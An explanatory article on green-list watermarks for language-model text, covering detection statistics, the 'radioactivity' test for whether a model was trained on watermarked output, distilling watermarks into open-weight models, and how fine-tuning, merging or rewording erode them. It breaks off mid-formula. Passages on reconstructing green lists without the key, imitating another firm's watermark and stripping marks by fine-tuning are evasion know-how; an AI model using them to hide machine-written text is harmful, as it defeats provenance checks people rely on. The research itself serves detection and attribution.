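# Does the Green-List Watermark Survive Model Training? The Radioactivity and Learnability Studies

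## How the green-list watermark works and why training might copy it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern added to a language model's output so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* that makes a secret, constantly changing selection of words slightly more likely to appear. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program with the right key can detect it by counting those words. Researchers still build on this design. For instance, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses it to mark reworded copies of a dataset, so that the owner can later show that a model trained on them.

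The watermark was originally meant to catch machine-written spam, fake reviews and student essays. But developers often train one language model on the output of another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Two studies examined what happens to the watermark in that case. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, looked for a trace of the watermark in the newly trained model. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tried to train a model that writes watermarked text by itself. The results of both studies depend heavily on how the watermark is put into the text.

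### Marking a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Llama 2, the Meta model that supplied the watermarked text in both studies, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software around the model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

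The watermark acts between the scoring and the draw. At each position the procedure runs as follows.

1. The model scores the whole vocabulary as usual.
2. The software combines the last k tokens with a secret key and feeds them to a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The number k is the window length.
3. The result sets the starting point of a random number generator, which picks out a fixed share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary. These tokens form the green list for this position, and all the others are red.
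4. The software adds a constant δ (delta), the bias, to the score of every green token.
5. The softmax converts the altered scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token.

Suppose the green tokens together hold 25% of the probability at some position. Adding δ = 2 to each green token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.39. The total green weight rises from 0.25 to 1.85 while the red weight stays at 0.75, so the green tokens' share rises to about 71%. With δ = 1, it would be about 48%.

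The bias has little effect where one token is far more likely than the rest. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99%, a bias of 2 raises the combined probability of the green tokens from 1% to about 7%, so "Obama" still nearly always follows. This protects the quality of the text but leaves predictable text only weakly watermarked. When detection failed in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, it was typically because the text contained a passage the model had memorised from human writing or a rigid template, such as a list of dates and times.

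This watermark is decoding-based, meaning that the software that picks each token adds it without changing the model. Anyone who runs the same model with ordinary software gets unmarked text. Users can therefore choose whether to watermark the output of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### Finding the mark by counting

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector goes through a text, recomputes the green list at each position from the k tokens before it, and counts how often the actual token is green. A writer who knows nothing of the key will hit the green list at a rate of about γ. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the z-score measures how far the count lies above that expectation:

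z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is about 6.5, and the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme without a watermark, is below one in a billion. Shorter texts can also be enough. One 36-token sample in the original paper had 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9, for a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

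A common threshold is z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used that threshold to detect 99.4% of about 500 watermarked passages of about 200 tokens, and flagged none of the human-written passages.

The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one chance assignment. Counting each combination of window and token only once corrects for this. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues later in 2023, found that false alarms were more frequent than the p-values implied without this correction, and that the false alarm rate closely matched the p-values with it.

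The follow-up also worked out how much text a weak signal needs. If the green tokens exceed their expected number by a fraction ε, the detector reaches a given z after

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. With γ = 0.25, a text that is 27.5% green instead of 25% reaches z = 4 after 4,800 tokens. At 25.25% green it takes 480,000. So a diluted watermark is still detectable, provided there is enough text. The team made this point about paraphrasing: 14 graduate students rewrote marked passages with the aim of removing the watermark, and the detector still caught them after about 800 tokens on average. The same arithmetic applies to a model that has absorbed a faint version of the green-list bias, because a tester can often get as much text out of a model as the test requires.

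### Why a model might absorb the pattern

Training a language model adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to each token that comes next in the training text. The model learns whatever regularities help with this, whether they come from grammar, facts about the world or an author's habits. The watermark is another such regularity. After a given window, green tokens appear more often than they would without the watermark, so a model can predict watermarked text better by slightly raising their probability, and it can learn to do this without the key.

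Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an attack in which someone without the key could collect a large amount of watermarked text, count which tokens follow each window of preceding tokens, and use the counts to reconstruct the green lists. Training picks up similar statistics as a side effect, whether or not the developer knows the text is watermarked.

Image watermarks generally do not survive training, so it was not obvious in advance that a text watermark would. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, wanted to mark a collection of pictures so that they could detect whether an image classifier had been trained on it. Ordinary watermarks leave no usable trace, they pointed out, because a classifier ignores features that do not help it assign the right label. They therefore designed a mark that does help. For each class of image, they chose a random direction in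 the classifier's internal representation and altered the pixels imperceptibly to shift the marked pictures in that direction. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate each direction with its class. The team could detect this with a p-value below 10⁻⁴ when only 1% of the training images were marked. They called such data radioactive, by analogy with the tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

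Sander and colleagues adopted the term "radioactivity" for text, where it means that watermarked training data leaves a statistically detectable trace in the model trained on it. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer watermark, still uses the term this way, for a model that inherits a detectable token bias. Text has an advantage over images here because the green list directly affects which token comes next, and a language model is trained to predict the next token. The watermark therefore doesn't have to be redesigned for a model to learn it.

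### How many green lists there are to learn

The main obstacle to copying the watermark is the number of green lists, which depends on k, the number of preceding tokens used to choose each list. At k = 0, the software ignores the preceding text and uses a single list. At k = 1, each possible preceding token has its own list, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 lists. At k = 2, there are 32,000 × 32,000 possible windows of preceding tokens, or about a billion.

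The lists are also unrelated to one another. Language models usually handle rare cases by analogy, so what a model has learned about "a large dog" helps with "a large cat". A hash function removes any such connection. The model being trained, the student, can't infer the green list after "in the" from the one after "of the", so it has to learn each list from encounters with that particular window. Each encounter reveals very little because it shows only one token, which may well be red, while the green list contains 8,000 tokens at γ = 0.25.

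Gu and colleagues trained a student on 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens. Dividing the token total by the number of windows shows how little training data there is for each window. The table lists this result with the median p-values they measured on 200-token texts, first for the watermarking software itself and then for the trained student (γ = 0.25, δ = 2).

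| Window length k | Possible windows | Average encounters per window | Median p-value, software | Median p-value, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 164 million | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 32,000 | about 5,100 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | about 1 billion | 0.16 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The software marks its text about equally well in every row. The student matches it at k = 0, falls behind at k = 1 and produces only a faint mark at k = 2. Some mark presumably remains at k = 2 because word pairs are so unevenly distributed. Most of the billion windows never occur in real text, but a few occur many thousands of times, and a student can learn something about those.

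For k = 2, Gu and colleagues used a hash that first adds the two tokens' ID numbers, so all pairs with the same sum share a list, and there are only about 64,000 different lists. A student model that picked up this addition rule could have learned the lists far faster. The p-value of 0.1 gives little sign that this happened, which is unsurprising because the ID numbers are arbitrary labels and nothing would lead the model to treat them as quantities. Sander and colleagues used a hash that depends on token order and has no such shortcut.

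Their results follow the same pattern. They trained models entirely on watermarked text with windows of different lengths, then tested the models for traces of the watermark. The average p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁴ at k = 1, 10⁻¹⁰ at k = 2 and only about 0.04 at k = 4, although the watermark was similarly easy to detect in the training texts themselves. They explain that with longer windows, the same combination of window and token recurs less often in the training data, so the model memorises it less well, and the training data covers a smaller fraction of the combinations that come up in the test.

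A longer window (a larger k) makes it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the green lists, but it also makes the simple version of the watermark more fragile, because changing one token scrambles the lists at the next k positions. The original paper therefore suggested a window of two or three tokens. The two later studies found that a long window also makes the watermark less likely to pass into another model.

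Two other watermarks appear in this research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised one at OpenAI in 2022. Like the green-list scheme, it hashes the last k tokens, but it uses the result to give each token a random number r between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes the other, which takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of the preceding tokens. Its detector aligns a text with that sequence. Aaronson's design has had more practical influence. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he describes it as the basis of Google's SynthID, on which Anthropic based the watermark it announced for its Claude models in 2026. As with the green-list scheme, the trace of Aaronson's watermark weakened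 in both studies as k grew.

### An accidental trace and a deliberate mark

Sander and colleagues imagine two parties, Alice and Bob, who do not cooperate. Alice runs a watermarked model. Bob fine-tunes his own model, meaning he further trains an already trained model on a smaller set of text, and some of that text came from Alice's model. He has no interest in the watermark and may not know about it. Alice wants to know whether Bob used her model's text, which may be only a small part of his fine-tuning data. Even a slight excess of green tokens is enough if chance cannot explain it, and she can pool the evidence from hundreds of thousands of tokens.

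In the study by Gu and colleagues, the developer wants the student to learn the watermark and can supply as much marked text as the budget allows. Their method, watermark distillation, trains the student to imitate a teacher model that runs with the watermarking software. The aim is a weights-based watermark, which the model's own parameters produce under ordinary sampling, so it would remain after a user downloaded the model and ran it with other software. They measure learnability, which is how well a model can acquire such a watermark. The standard is much higher than Alice's, because each text of a few hundred tokens has to be recognisable as watermarked by itself.

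If 27.5% of a student model's tokens are green, where chance would give 25%, the watermark is detectable in a large sample but not in a single short text. A 200-token text would contain about 55 green tokens instead of 50, for a z-score of 0.8, which no detector would flag. Over 100,000 distinct tokens, the same bias gives a z-score of about 18.

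## Testing whether a model was trained on watermarked text

Sander and colleagues found that running Alice's ordinary watermark detector on text from Bob's model is too weak a test. The green lists for different windows are unrelated, so Bob's model can only favour green tokens after windows that occurred in the watermarked part of its training data. After any other window, its tokens are green at the chance rate, and ordinary output contains enough of these tokens to hide the signal. The team therefore built a test that concentrates on windows Bob's model was probably trained on.

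### What Alice knows and what she can see

The test has four versions, depending on Alice's access to Bob's model and her knowledge of his data. With open access, for instance when Bob has published the parameters, she can feed any text into the model and read its scores for every possible next token. With closed access, she sees only the text the model returns, as with most chatbots.

In the supervised setting, Alice has the watermarked text that Bob may have trained on, perhaps because he queried her model from an identifiable account and she kept the answers. In the unsupervised setting, she has no such record, perhaps because Bob used other people's accounts. Sander and colleagues consider this setting the most realistic.

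The team use two numbers to describe intermediate cases. The proportion ρ (rho) is the share of Bob's fine-tuning data that came from Alice's model. The degree of supervision d is the share of Alice's records that Bob trained on. If Bob requested a million answers and trained on 10,000 of them, and these made up a tenth of his fine-tuning data, then d is 1% and ρ is 10%. In the unsupervised setting, d is 0.

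The paper defines radioactivity relative to a statistical test and a significance level α:

- **Text radioactivity:** a dataset is α-radioactive if the test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that Bob did not train on that dataset.
- **Model radioactivity:** Alice's model is α-radioactive if the test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that Bob did not train on any of her model's outputs.

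A smaller α means stronger radioactivity. If Alice can't say which texts Bob used, she can still try to establish model radioactivity.

### Running the test

1. Alice chooses watermarked text that resembles Bob's likely training data. In the supervised setting she takes it from her records. Otherwise she generates new watermarked text of the same kind, such as English dialogues.
2. She collects tokens from Bob's model. With open access, she feeds the watermarked text through the model and notes which token it rates most likely at each position. The team call this "reading mode". With closed access, she prompts the model with instructions from her text, collects the answers, and keeps only the tokens whose window occurs somewhere in her watermarked text.
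3. She removes repeated material that could distort the count.
4. She counts the green tokens and computes the p-value.

In reading mode, the window at each position comes from Alice's text, and Bob's model supplies only the token that she scores. She can therefore check how the model responds to exactly the windows that preceded green tokens in her text. With closed access she can't control which windows come up, so she has to generate a lot of text and filter out much of it. In a supervised test with 1% watermarked training data, this filtering improved the p-value after 75,000 tokens from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

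If Bob's model never encountered the watermark, each of the N scored tokens has a probability γ of being green, and the number of green tokens, S, follows a binomial distribution. The probability of more than t green tokens is then

P(S > t) = I_γ(t + 1, N − t)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that gives this probability without simulation.

Suppose Alice scores 225,000 tokens with γ = 0.25. She expects 56,250 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 205. If 25.5% are green, she counts 57,375, which gives a z-score of about 5.5 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

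Later researchers still use both procedures. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), for example, uses them as baselines and calls the closed version "generation mode".

### Avoiding false alarms

A test that can detect an excess of half a percentage point will also pick up small biases that have nothing to do with training. The most important bias comes from copying. In Sander and colleagues' example, a watermarked text contains "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." Suppose "nice" is green after "weather is". When Bob's model reaches the second "weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because the same sentence appears just before. The prediction is green only because the model is repeating Alice's watermarked text. With closed access, the same thing happens when a watermarked prompt includes an instruction to repeat a sentence.

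Alice therefore scores each combination of window and next token only once, as in ordinary watermark detection. She also skips any token whose window has already appeared in the text the model is processing or, with closed access, in the prompt. In the weather example, she scores only the prediction after the first "weather is".

The team checked the rules on a model that they had fine-tuned on unwatermarked instructions. A valid test should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. They scored about a million tokens. With only the rule against repeated combinations, the average p-value was 0.053 with open access and below 10⁻³⁰ with closed access. In the closed-access case, Alice would have been almost certain that Bob had used her text when he had not. With both rules, the average was 0.46 with open access and 0.42 with closed access.

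To save computing power, the team used one clean model and varied the watermark, the key or the test text, rather than training many. The average stayed slightly below 0.5, which they attribute to remaining dependence between sequences shorter than the full window.

The key itself is another possible source of error. The p-value formula treats the key as random, but Alice has one fixed key, and its green lists may happen to favour common phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can move the green share of unwatermarked text from, say, 50% to 50.5%. Over 225,000 tokens, that shift would produce a z-score of about 4.7. To avoid this, they tried 50 keys on unwatermarked text and chose the one whose p-values were closest to an even spread. Alice would have to do this before she starts watermarking,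 because she can't change the key of text that Bob already has.

The test also requires a watermark that acts on each token separately. WaterMax instead generates several unbiased versions of a passage and keeps the one with the best watermark score. Fernandez and colleagues got a false alarm from WaterMax text, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶, while text with the ordinary green-list watermark gave a p-value of 0.93 in the same experiment. The false alarm occurs because WaterMax tends to keep passages in which the likely next tokens happen to be green, and a model that has never seen the watermark will predict many of the same tokens.

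### How little watermarked data the test can detect

For the main experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B as Alice's model. They gave it an instruction and three examples of instructions with answers, asked for 20 more, and repeated this until they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They made one version with a watermark (k = 2, γ = 0.25, δ = 3) and one without. At this strength, about 100 tokens of the watermarked text are enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

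Bob's model was Llama-1-7B, which Meta had trained on different data from Llama 2. The team fine-tuned it for three epochs, or passes through the data, on six equally sized mixtures containing between 0% and 100% watermarked pairs. They then scored 225,000 tokens with open access and 600,000 with closed access. The 600,000 were left from about 1.5 million generated tokens after filtering and de-duplication.

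| Setting | Access | Watermarked share of training data | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Open | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Supervised | Closed | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unsupervised | Open | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Unsupervised | Open | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unsupervised | Closed | 10% | about 10⁻⁵ |

One percent of the training data is only 1,000 pairs, or about 140,000 tokens. The supervised test can detect this amount because it uses the same texts that Bob used. Under open access, the model makes each prediction from the same context as in training. Under closed access, the original questions tend to produce answers close to the watermarked ones. The unsupervised test depends on the overlap between Bob's data and Alice's newly generated text, which is considerable for common word pairs but far from complete.

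The closed, unsupervised result is the least reliable. In a separate analysis with 10% watermarked data, the average p-value over ten runs was 10⁻⁵·², but the weakest run reached only 10⁻²·⁴, or about 0.004. The paper averages log₁₀ p, so its averages are not exact p-values. The runs used different test texts on the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if Bob trained his model again.

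Alice's records help a great deal even if Bob used only part of the text in them. With open access and 5% of the training data watermarked, the average log₁₀ p was −5.8 when Bob had used 0.1% of the text in Alice's records, −16.0 when he had used 5%, and below −30 when he had used 10%.

Bob would have little reason to notice the watermark. Llama-1 averaged 15.8 on four benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming after fine-tuning on unwatermarked data, and 15.7 after fine-tuning on fully watermarked data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 33.6 and 31.0 respectively, up from 28.4 before fine-tuning.

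Sander and colleagues caution that the 5% threshold depends on the watermark and on how Bob trains his model. They expect the comparisons between settings, such as the advantage of open access, to carry over more reliably than the absolute numbers.

### What strengthens or weakens the trace

The trace grows stronger as Bob's model fits the watermarked data more closely. The team varied the training while keeping the data fully watermarked, then tested each model with open access in the unsupervised setting, scoring only 10,000 tokens each time. The standard version updated all the parameters for three epochs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which sets the size of each update.

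| Training of Bob's model | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| Standard version | −32.4 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −49.6 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | −58.0 |
| One epoch | −20.8 |
| Four epochs | −34.8 |
| Low-rank adapters (Q-LoRA) | −11.0 |
| Larger model (13 billion parameters) | −33.2 |

Low-rank adapters are small sets of added parameters that Bob can train while leaving the original ones unchanged. They are popular because they need much less memory. They weakened the trace substantially here but did not remove it. *TextSeal* also reports clear detection in a student trained with such adapters. The size of Alice's model made almost no difference, as the average stayed between −31 and −32 when larger Llama 2 models generated the text.

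Alice influences detection most through the window length k, and a longer window weakens it. The p-values given earlier, about 10⁻⁴⁴ at k = 1 and 0.04 at k = 4, came from closed-access tests of 30,000 tokens on models trained on continuations of Wikipedia articles. For Aaronson's watermark, the average log₁₀ p was −47.2 at k = 1, −18.4 at k = 2 and −2.8 at k = 4.

The rest of Bob's training data matters too. When 10% of the data was watermarked, the average was −15 if the rest was unwatermarked output from the same Llama 2 model and −32 if it was human-written. Sander and colleagues suspect that the human text shared fewer token sequences with the watermarked text. Unwatermarked output from Alice's model would contain many of the same phrases without the green bias, and training on these would partly undo what Bob's model had learned from the watermarked text.

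The test text also has to match the training text. Sander and colleagues took a model trained on watermarked English and prompted it with Wikipedia articles in five languages, scoring 250,000 tokens per language.

| Language | log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| English | below −50 |
| French | −7.8 |
| Spanish | −5.7 |
| German | −4.0 |
| Catalan | −2.1 |

If Alice doesn't know which language or subject Bob's data covered, she can test several and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and compares the sum with the distribution expected by chance. The combined p-value for the five languages was below 10⁻⁵⁰. Without English, the other four p-values would combine to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ if the tests were independent.

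Bob may also try to remove the trace by fine-tuning the model again on human-written text. The team tested this with conversations from the Open Assistant project, using a model whose earlier fine-tuning data had been 10% watermarked. The average log₁₀ p in the open, unsupervised setting went from −15 to −8. For such small p-values, the exponent grows roughly with the square of the z-score, so roughly halving the exponent means that the excess of green tokens fell by only about 30%, assuming the same number of scored tokens. Alice could in principle make up for this by scoring twice as many tokens, but the gain may be smaller in practice because the team found that p-values level off once the sample is large enough.

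In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) mentions two other defences Bob could try before or during training. He could reword the watermarked text, or use differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Neither the thesis nor the original paper tests these defences. Rewording would replace many of the windows and green tokens before training, so it could well weaken the watermark's trace more than a second round of fine-tuning would.

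### Comparison with membership inference

Alice might not need a watermark if she knows which texts to check. She could use membership inference, a family of methods for deciding whether a model has trained on a particular text, usually from how well the model predicts it. Sander and colleagues adapted it to whole collections of text. They cut Alice's records into 256-token pieces and measured the loss of Bob's model on each piece, meaning how badly the model predicted it. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so they adjusted the loss for how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the piece.

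They then compared these losses with those on new text from Alice's model, which Bob could not have used. If Bob trained on the records, his model should predict them better than the new text. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of losses and converts it into a p-value.

With open access and complete records, membership inference gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰, so a watermark adds little in that case. But if Bob trained on only a small part of what Alice recorded, the unused texts obscure the difference. Membership inference stopped working when he had used less than about 2% of the records, while the watermark test still gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data was watermarked. Membership inference can't be used without records of Bob's text. It also requires the model's loss on each text, which Alice can't measure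 if she sees only the model's answers.

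## Training the watermark into an open model and keeping it there

Users of an open-weight model can switch off a watermark that is added during decoding, so a developer who wants the model's output marked has to change the parameters to make the model itself assign higher probability to green tokens.

### Two ways to train the student

Gu and colleagues tested two forms of watermark distillation. In logit-based distillation, named after the logits, or scores, that a model gives to tokens, the teacher and the student read the same text. At each position the watermarking software adjusts the teacher's probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the adjusted ones. For one text, the student's loss is

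L_logit = Σ_t Σ_v q(v | c_t) log [q(v | c_t) / p(v | c_t)]

where c_t is the text before position t, v runs over the vocabulary, q is the teacher's watermarked probability and p is the student's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. The loss never uses the token that actually comes next, so the text can be ordinary human writing.

In sampling-based distillation, the teacher first writes watermarked text and the student then fine-tunes on it in the usual way. The loss is

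L_sampling = −Σ_t log p(x_t | c_t)

where x_t is the token that the teacher's software picked. It is large when the student gave that token a low probability. Over many samples, this loss pulls the student towards the same watermarked probabilities. But each position reveals only one token, whereas logit-based distillation shows the student the raised probability of every green token at once.

Logit-based distillation compares probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary, and the developer needs the teacher's full probabilities. A developer who wants to mark a model before releasing it meets both requirements, because the original model can be the teacher and a copy of it the student. Logit-based distillation also avoids generating training text, which is slow. Sampling-based distillation is the right choice when the vocabularies differ or when only the teacher's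 text is available, so an outsider can use it to imitate another company's watermark.

How well a student model learns a watermark also depends on the watermarking scheme. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme starts each text at some point in its secret sequence, and a student can infer that point only from text that already carries the watermark. With 256 possible starting points, the median p-value was 0.08 after logit-based distillation and 10⁻⁴, the test's minimum, after sampling-based distillation.

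### How much of the watermark the student learns

The main experiment used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. Each student trained on about 164 million tokens, which took four to six hours on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the time to generate text for the sampling-based version. Gu and colleagues then had each model write 200-token continuations of 5,000 news articles. They also measured the text's perplexity, which shows how badly a larger model, Llama 2 13B, predicts it. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing. The unwatermarked model's text had a perplexity of 11.8.

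| Window length k | Bias δ | Median p-value: software | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student | Perplexity: software | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 17.5 | 17.3 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.5 | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 19.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 13.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 |
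| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

Showing the student the whole green list at each position lowered the median p-value about a hundredfold at k = 1 and δ = 2. It made little difference at k = 2, where most windows rarely recur in the training text. When the team trained the logit-based k = 2 student for five times as many steps on more data, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. The student was still learning, but a typical 200-token text from it would not pass a strict detection threshold.

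Most of the loss in fluency comes from the watermark itself. Applying it in software, without distillation, raises perplexity from 11.8 to about 17 at δ = 2. Logit-based distillation adds at most about one more point, and sampling-based distillation adds two to three. Halving the bias to δ = 1 preserves fluency much better, but the watermark in the k = 1 students is then too weak to detect in a single text.

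Users of an open model can also change how they sample from it, which does not weaken the watermark and often strengthens it. Lowering the temperature, a common way to make output more predictable, divides all the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. This enlarges the learned bias along with every other difference between tokens. For the logit-based k = 1 student, the median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ at the standard temperature to 10⁻¹² when always picking the most likely token. The watermark also withstood random deletions and insertions affecting up to about 20–30% of the tokens.

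To test a student with a different vocabulary, the team trained Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model from another family, on Llama 2's watermarked text. At k = 1 and δ = 2, the trained student reached a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶, close to the larger student's result. But its perplexity was 56.0, compared with 26.4 for the original Pythia and 34.7 for Pythia with the watermarking software.

When Gu and colleagues watermarked half the training samples with one key and half with another, then mixed them, the student learned both marks, but considerably more weakly. For the sampling-based k = 1 student, the median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.01 for one key and 0.03 for the other. Text marked with one key looks unmarked under the other, so only half the training data carried each key's bias. A developer who wants a strong mark in an open model is better off using a single key.

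### What happens when users modify the model

People who download open models often fine-tune them. To simulate this, Gu and colleagues trained their logit-based students for another 2,500 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. This training used about 41 million tokens, a quarter of the amount used to teach the watermark, and removed all three types of watermark they tested. Green tokens are no more common than chance in ordinary text, so a model can predict that text better by unlearning its bias toward them.

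In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) measured this loss and compared it with the effects of other common modifications. They call a watermark durable if it survives such changes. They distilled the green-list watermark (k = 1, δ = 2) into Llama 2 7B, modified the model, and had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens each. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of unwatermarked texts.

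They gave the same treatment to two methods that edit the parameters directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of the existing parameters, and its detector checks whether a text fits the model better when those parameters move in the direction of the added numbers. Unremovable adds a fixed random bonus or penalty to each token's score. Despite its name, Unremovable is easy for a user to remove, because it needs an extra component that standard models don't have.

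| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the parameters | 98–100% | 91–97% | not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Web text, low-rank adapters, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Web text, all parameters, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
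| Web text, all parameters, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Mathematics, all parameters, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Quantization stores the parameters with less precision, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both are designed to save memory while changing the model's output as little as possible, so they also preserve the watermark. Merging combines the parameters of two models into one. If one of them has no watermark, the merged model's bias is weaker.

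Fine-tuning on mathematics damaged the watermark less than fine-tuning on web text did, but the table's figures come from news-style writing. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same models on mathematical text, the watermark was much weaker. A model fine-tuned for a special purpose may therefore lose the watermark in the kind of text its users want from it.

These results are consistent with the trace that Sander and colleagues still found after a second round of fine-tuning, because their test pools a very large, selected sample of predictions instead of judging single texts of 200 tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues' figures suggest that a similar trace remains in the distilled models. After 2,500 steps on web text, the detector flagged 22 of 100 texts, compared with about five expected by chance. The excess is clear across the whole sample, but it is little help in deciding whether a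 particular text came from the model.

### Training for durability

One possible remedy is more training. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark into GPT-2, a much smaller model, with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it was 81%, compared with 48%. A model that had learned the watermark from scratch, without earlier training on unmarked text, reached 91% after the mathematics fine-tuning. These gains are modest for more than 200 times as much training data, and a large model would need far more compute.

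They also tried to keep the watermark out of the parameters that fine-tuning changes most. They distilled the watermark into the model, removed it by fine-tuning, and measured how far each parameter was from its original value after each step. Then they distilled the watermark into the original model again, training only the parameters that had been further from their original values before the removal than after it. This hardly changed detection after full fine-tuning on web text, which was 34% after 500 steps and 22% after 2,500.

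*OpenMarkX* (2025) trains the model and the watermark rule together, and simulates later modifications by changing the model's parameters in ways that push it towards unmarked text. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, it detected 70% of texts at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 48% for the best rival. After 1,500 steps, the figures were 37% and 23%. *MarkTune* (2025) instead rewards a model for producing text that GaussMark's detector recognises, and penalises it for straying from high-quality writing. It reports a balance between quality and detection close to that of decoding-based watermarks.

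Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, adapted logit-based distillation to withstand merging. At each training step they create a temporary model with the parameters

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

where θ is the student, θ₀ is the original unmarked model and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They compare this mixture, instead of the student itself, with the watermarked teacher, and then update the student. The student thus learns a mark that remains visible when its parameters make up only part of a model.

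They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with k = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate. Before the model was modified, the watermark was detected in 98.0% of English texts, about the same as the 98.7% for standard distillation. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on German and another on mathematics, and merged the two in equal parts. The table shows the detection rates for the merged model.

| Type of text | Standard distillation | Merge-resistant training |
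|---|---|---|
| English | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| German | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 8.3% | 53.0% |

The watermark was far easier to detect in the merged model's German text than in the German copy's, which had a detection rate of 17.1%. This is probably because each copy had lost the watermark mainly in its own subject, and averaging the parameters partly reversed both losses. The training did little to prevent those losses, since the German copy's detection rate on German text was almost as high with standard distillation, at 14.0%.

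### Writing the green lists into the last layer

Distillation at k = 1 has to teach the student 32,000 unrelated green lists by example. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid this by using only 254 lists and writing them directly into the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a vector h, the model's internal representation of the text so far, by a matrix U to obtain the score of every token. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, where

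ΔW = G S P

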